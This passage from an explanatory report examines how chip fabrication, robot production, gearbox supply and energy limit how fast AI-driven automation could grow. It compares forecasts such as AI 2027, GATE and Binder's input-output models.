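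Some of these limits can loosen. ASML's next machine prints about 13% more wafers an hour, so if all the machines were the new model, 30% more of them would add 47% more capacity. Better yields, smaller circuits and customers who pay for new production lines also help.

### How many robots people could build

Robots might remove some of these limits by building the factories themselves, but they would first have to exist in large numbers. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how fast production could grow if humanoids became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. Their estimates assume that people run the factories, and mostly leave out robots that build robots.

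With unlimited money, a new robot factory would take six to nine months in China and at least two years in most Western countries. Converting a car plant in the United States would take six to ten months. High-precision reducers, the gearboxes in a robot's joints, would run out before most other parts. The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's parts list uses six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 robots a year if no other customers bought any. Production of cycloidal reducers sets the same limit.

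The researchers consider a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck and probably robots with simple hands. By comparison, manufacturers shipped at least 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026.

The researchers also looked at how much past surges in demand had sped up production of goods such as American fighter planes in the Second World War and drones in Ukraine. That method gave an estimate of 10 to 30 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. Counting factories and gearboxes lowered the estimate considerably.

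80,000 Hours gives a far higher figure. It notes that the world makes about 90 million cars a year and says converted car factories might produce 100 million to a billion human-sized robots. Car factories have enough space, but they don't make planetary reducers, a type of gearbox. Building 100 million robots of Denain and Rivière's type would take 600 million of these reducers a year, 200 times present output.

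Robots would also help less in final assembly than one might expect. Denain and Rivière estimate that companies would need about 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers to make 10 million humanoids a year. At that rate, the robots made in a single week could replace all of these workers, so labour in these factories is not the main limit. Robots would make much more difference if they also built and ran the gearbox factories, machine-tool plants, mines and power stations.

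### How fast robots could build more robots

In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how fast such an economy could grow, using official 2017 tables of what each of about 400 American industries buys from the others. Binder assumes that computers and $30,000 robots replace the workers and that the economy reinvests all its output, then finds the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together.

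With factories running day and night apart from maintenance, the economy doubles every ten and a half months. A one-year construction delay for buildings lengthens the doubling time to only 14 months, and a two-year delay to 17. A two-year delay means a construction time of about four years, because builders add materials gradually and the delay is the average time between adding materials and finishing the building.

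Binder then adds costlier minerals and energy, a six-month delay for buildings and a one-month delay for equipment. The doubling time becomes 14 months, or about 26 if people consume part of the output. In the third part, Binder lets industries choose methods that suit cheap robot labour, such as older methods that use fewer machines and more workers. The estimated doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

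These rates describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. In the fastest-growing economy in Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with 1% in the United States today. Binder estimates that shifting to this mix would take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in the next two, while robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains that the whole economy has no single doubling date because industries grow at very different speeds.

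Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* also accounts for improvements in the robots themselves. It estimates that the number of robots will double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. If the first doubling took a year, then after one to five doublings the number would be doubling in six months.

### Objections to a robot-built economy

Binder counts the time a factory takes to make a product but leaves out the time a customer waits in the queue. A large transformer takes about three months to make, yet buyers can wait years for one. Leaving out queues makes sense for the long run, when each industry has grown to the right size, but it hides the worst delays of the first few years, when everyone wants the same machines. The 2017 tables also describe an industry that had not yet begun volume production with EUV. They show how much equipment an average chip factory buys, but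 not what happens if the only company that makes one of the machines can't keep up with demand.

Robots could also fail to pay for themselves if their hands wear out too quickly. Binder values a robot's work at $30 an hour, so a $30,000 machine that works around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. Tesla's older hands reportedly cost $6,000 each and lasted six weeks. Assuming a 40-hour week, a pair would cost $50 per hour of work, more than the work is worth. To bring this down to $3, the hands would have to last about 4,000 hours, 17 times as long. Simple grippers avoid much of the problem, and Binder expects factories to change their tools to suit the grippers.

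Energy sets another limit. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that a factory powered by solar panels can't copy itself as fast as Forethought suggests, because making the panels takes energy too. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder finds that energy production is the tightest bottleneck with current technology. The economy's maximum growth rate is 1 divided by the time its power plants take to make up for everything used to build them. If that takes a year, output needs at least eight months to double. In the first part, Binder estimates doubling times of about 18 months for an economy that runs on solar power and batteries, and 17 months for a nuclear one.

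Some tasks may still need people. Binder replies that if humans had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, because the people freed from the other 19 tasks could move to the remaining one. This is a good answer for labour if people can learn that task. But it doesn't work for scarce parts, because a manufacturer short of gearboxes can't use surplus cameras instead.

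A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from the first fully capable humanoid to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired ones. Denain and Rivière's figures imply a time close to the lower end of that range. If production reaches 3 million a year at the end of 2030 and then doubles every year, the total built passes 100 million in mid-2035, or in early 2038 if production doubles every two years. Those dates are about seven and a half and ten years after the breakthrough Denain and Rivière imagine for the end of 2027.

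### How the forecasts treat these delays

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its authors considered that the most likely single year at the time, though it was not their median estimate. 80,000 Hours uses the scenario as an example of a fast takeoff, in which steady progress leads to an intelligence explosion lasting three to twelve months. The time needed to build chip factories hardly slows this part of the scenario, because the first gains come from better software on existing chips.

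The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous version did, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point, not because of hardware. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the forecast slightly earlier.

That update also added a missing delay. In the older version, AI systems benefited from a better algorithm as soon as someone found it, but a company usually has to train a new model first. Including the training time made very fast takeoffs less likely. One forecaster suspected that other delays were still missing, and gave a 25% chance that they would lengthen the step from automated coding to expert-level AI to at least six months.

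The model also leaves out AI's effect on chip research and production, which makes very slow takeoffs look more likely than they should. The same forecaster thought that including this effect would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely. Because the model omits both delays and hardware automation, its range of forecasts is too wide at both the fast and slow ends.

Epoch AI's *GATE* treats a shortage as a higher price. If x is the share by which new chips expand the world's stock in a year, each unit of computing power costs this many times the usual price:

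cost multiple = ((1 + a·x)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ·a·x)

The constants a and χ set how steeply costs rise, and Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2. With a = 1 and χ = 3, the price is multiplied by 1.3 when the stock expands by 30%, by 2.3 when it doubles, and by 7 when it quadruples. However, the equations include no minimum construction time, so in the model an investor with enough money can always get chips sooner. A fab customer in 2026 could pay for priority, but could not get chips at any price from a fab that nobody had started building.

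This helps explain some of *GATE*'s extreme results. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that its default settings call for $25 trillion of investment in AI in 2025 and give economic growth of 23% in 2027, a rate they considered extremely unlikely. They also tested three things that could slow growth: uncertain investors, AI developers who capture only part of the benefits, and workers who can't change jobs. Growth still reached 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks, but none of these tests accounted for the years it takes to build a fab.

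Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025) puts growth at 2 to 20 times the usual 3% a year over the whole period of automation, roughly a decade. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model lets AI replace manual workers without any robots. But the model also leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which could make growth faster.

Davidson and colleagues give each feedback loop its own delay and describe three possible scenarios instead of predicting a date. In the gradual and bumpy scenarios, AI far beyond human ability arrives only after long waits and a large industrial expansion. In the rapid scenario, software becomes at least a million times as efficient within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in chip technology and production before they can slow its progress.

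| Forecast | How it treats hardware delays | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Starts with software on existing chips | Explosion within 3–12 months |
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | Adds time for retraining; leaves out faster chip research | Very fast takeoffs less likely |
| *GATE* | Raises costs, with no minimum wait; leaves out robots | Growth of 6–60% a year over about a decade |
| Davidson and colleagues | Months for software and chips, years for fabs | Gradual, bumpy or rapid, depending on software |
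| Binder | Includes construction time but not queues | Several years of changeover, then doubling about yearly |
| Denain and Rivière | Count factories and parts | 1.5–10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 |

These predictions measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. AI could become much better at research within a year while the number of robots and power plants hardly changes. *AI 2027* and *GATE* do disagree about whether software can improve quickly without a growing supply of chips. Potlogea and Ho note that the usual version of a software explosion can't happen in *GATE*, because software in the model can't improve that fast unless the whole economy grows at absurd rates.

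### Can software progress without new chips?

If AI can keep improving on the chips that companies already own, delays at fabs may not matter until after an intelligence explosion. According to studies cited in *GATE*, the computing power needed to train a neural network to a given standard has halved every 9 to 16 months. At that rate, software would become 2.6 to 5.4 times as efficient in the 22 months between a finished chip design and volume production, and every existing chip would benefit. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* attributes about half of all AI scaling since 2020 to algorithms.

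Software may also have far more room for improvement than chips. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could become about 10 trillion times as efficient before it reaches its limits, compared with a million times for chip technology.

80,000 Hours describes what a moderate speed-up might look like. The number of copies of an AI model that companies can run on the same chips has more than tripled each year. If AI researchers made three years of such progress in one, 10 million AI workers would become 270 million without any new chips.

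How much AI already speeds up this research is disputed. The 2026 update cites a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees estimated a fourfold speed-up on average, up from 1.25-fold seven months earlier. The forecasters acknowledge that the employees may have overestimated the speed-up, but this would explain the increase only if their bias had also grown quickly.

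Research speeds up less than coding does, because coding is only part of a researcher's work. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, doing it four times as fast makes the researcher 1.6 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double the researcher's speed. The 1.6 figure is close to an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, also cited in the update, that AI had made AI research labour overall 1.7 times as productive. All these figures predate GPT-6.2 Astra.

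The disagreement about today's speed-up affects the forecast less than an error in the growth rate would. One of the forecasters assumes that coding is now twice as fast, that the gain above 1 doubles every five months, and that a 20-fold speed-up means full automation of coding. On these assumptions, full automation takes 21 months from mid-2026. If the current speed-up is only 1.2, it takes 33 months, a year longer. Doubling every ten months instead of five would add 21 months to the first estimate.

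Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, also shows rapid progress. The update put the leading score at 161 and its growth at about 15 points a year. But the companies were adding computing power at the same time, so the index can't show how fast software would improve on its own.

The same problem affects the history of algorithms, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose a company can run 100 experiments a year, each using 1% of its chips, and then makes its software twice as efficient. If small models are enough to test its next ideas, it can run 200 experiments, and software progress speeds up further software progress. But some ideas work in a small model and fail in a large one. If the company has to test them on larger models that need twice as much computation, it can still run only 100.

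*AI 2027* answers that smarter researchers use computing power more efficiently, for example by choosing better experiments. That would stretch the supply of chips, though nobody knows how far. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, the research group Epoch AI expects slower growth in computing power to slow AI progress, because the abilities of AI models have been closely linked to computing power. It also expects investors to expand step by step, since a thousandfold increase in computing power would cost at least a thousand times as much and nobody can be sure of the return.

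Most of the physical economy also could not speed up after a software explosion until new hardware was built. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can copy themselves, would greatly increase economic growth. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone. If software improved a thousandfold next year, most of the EUV machines ASML delivered that year would still be built from parts that its suppliers had begun making before the improvement.
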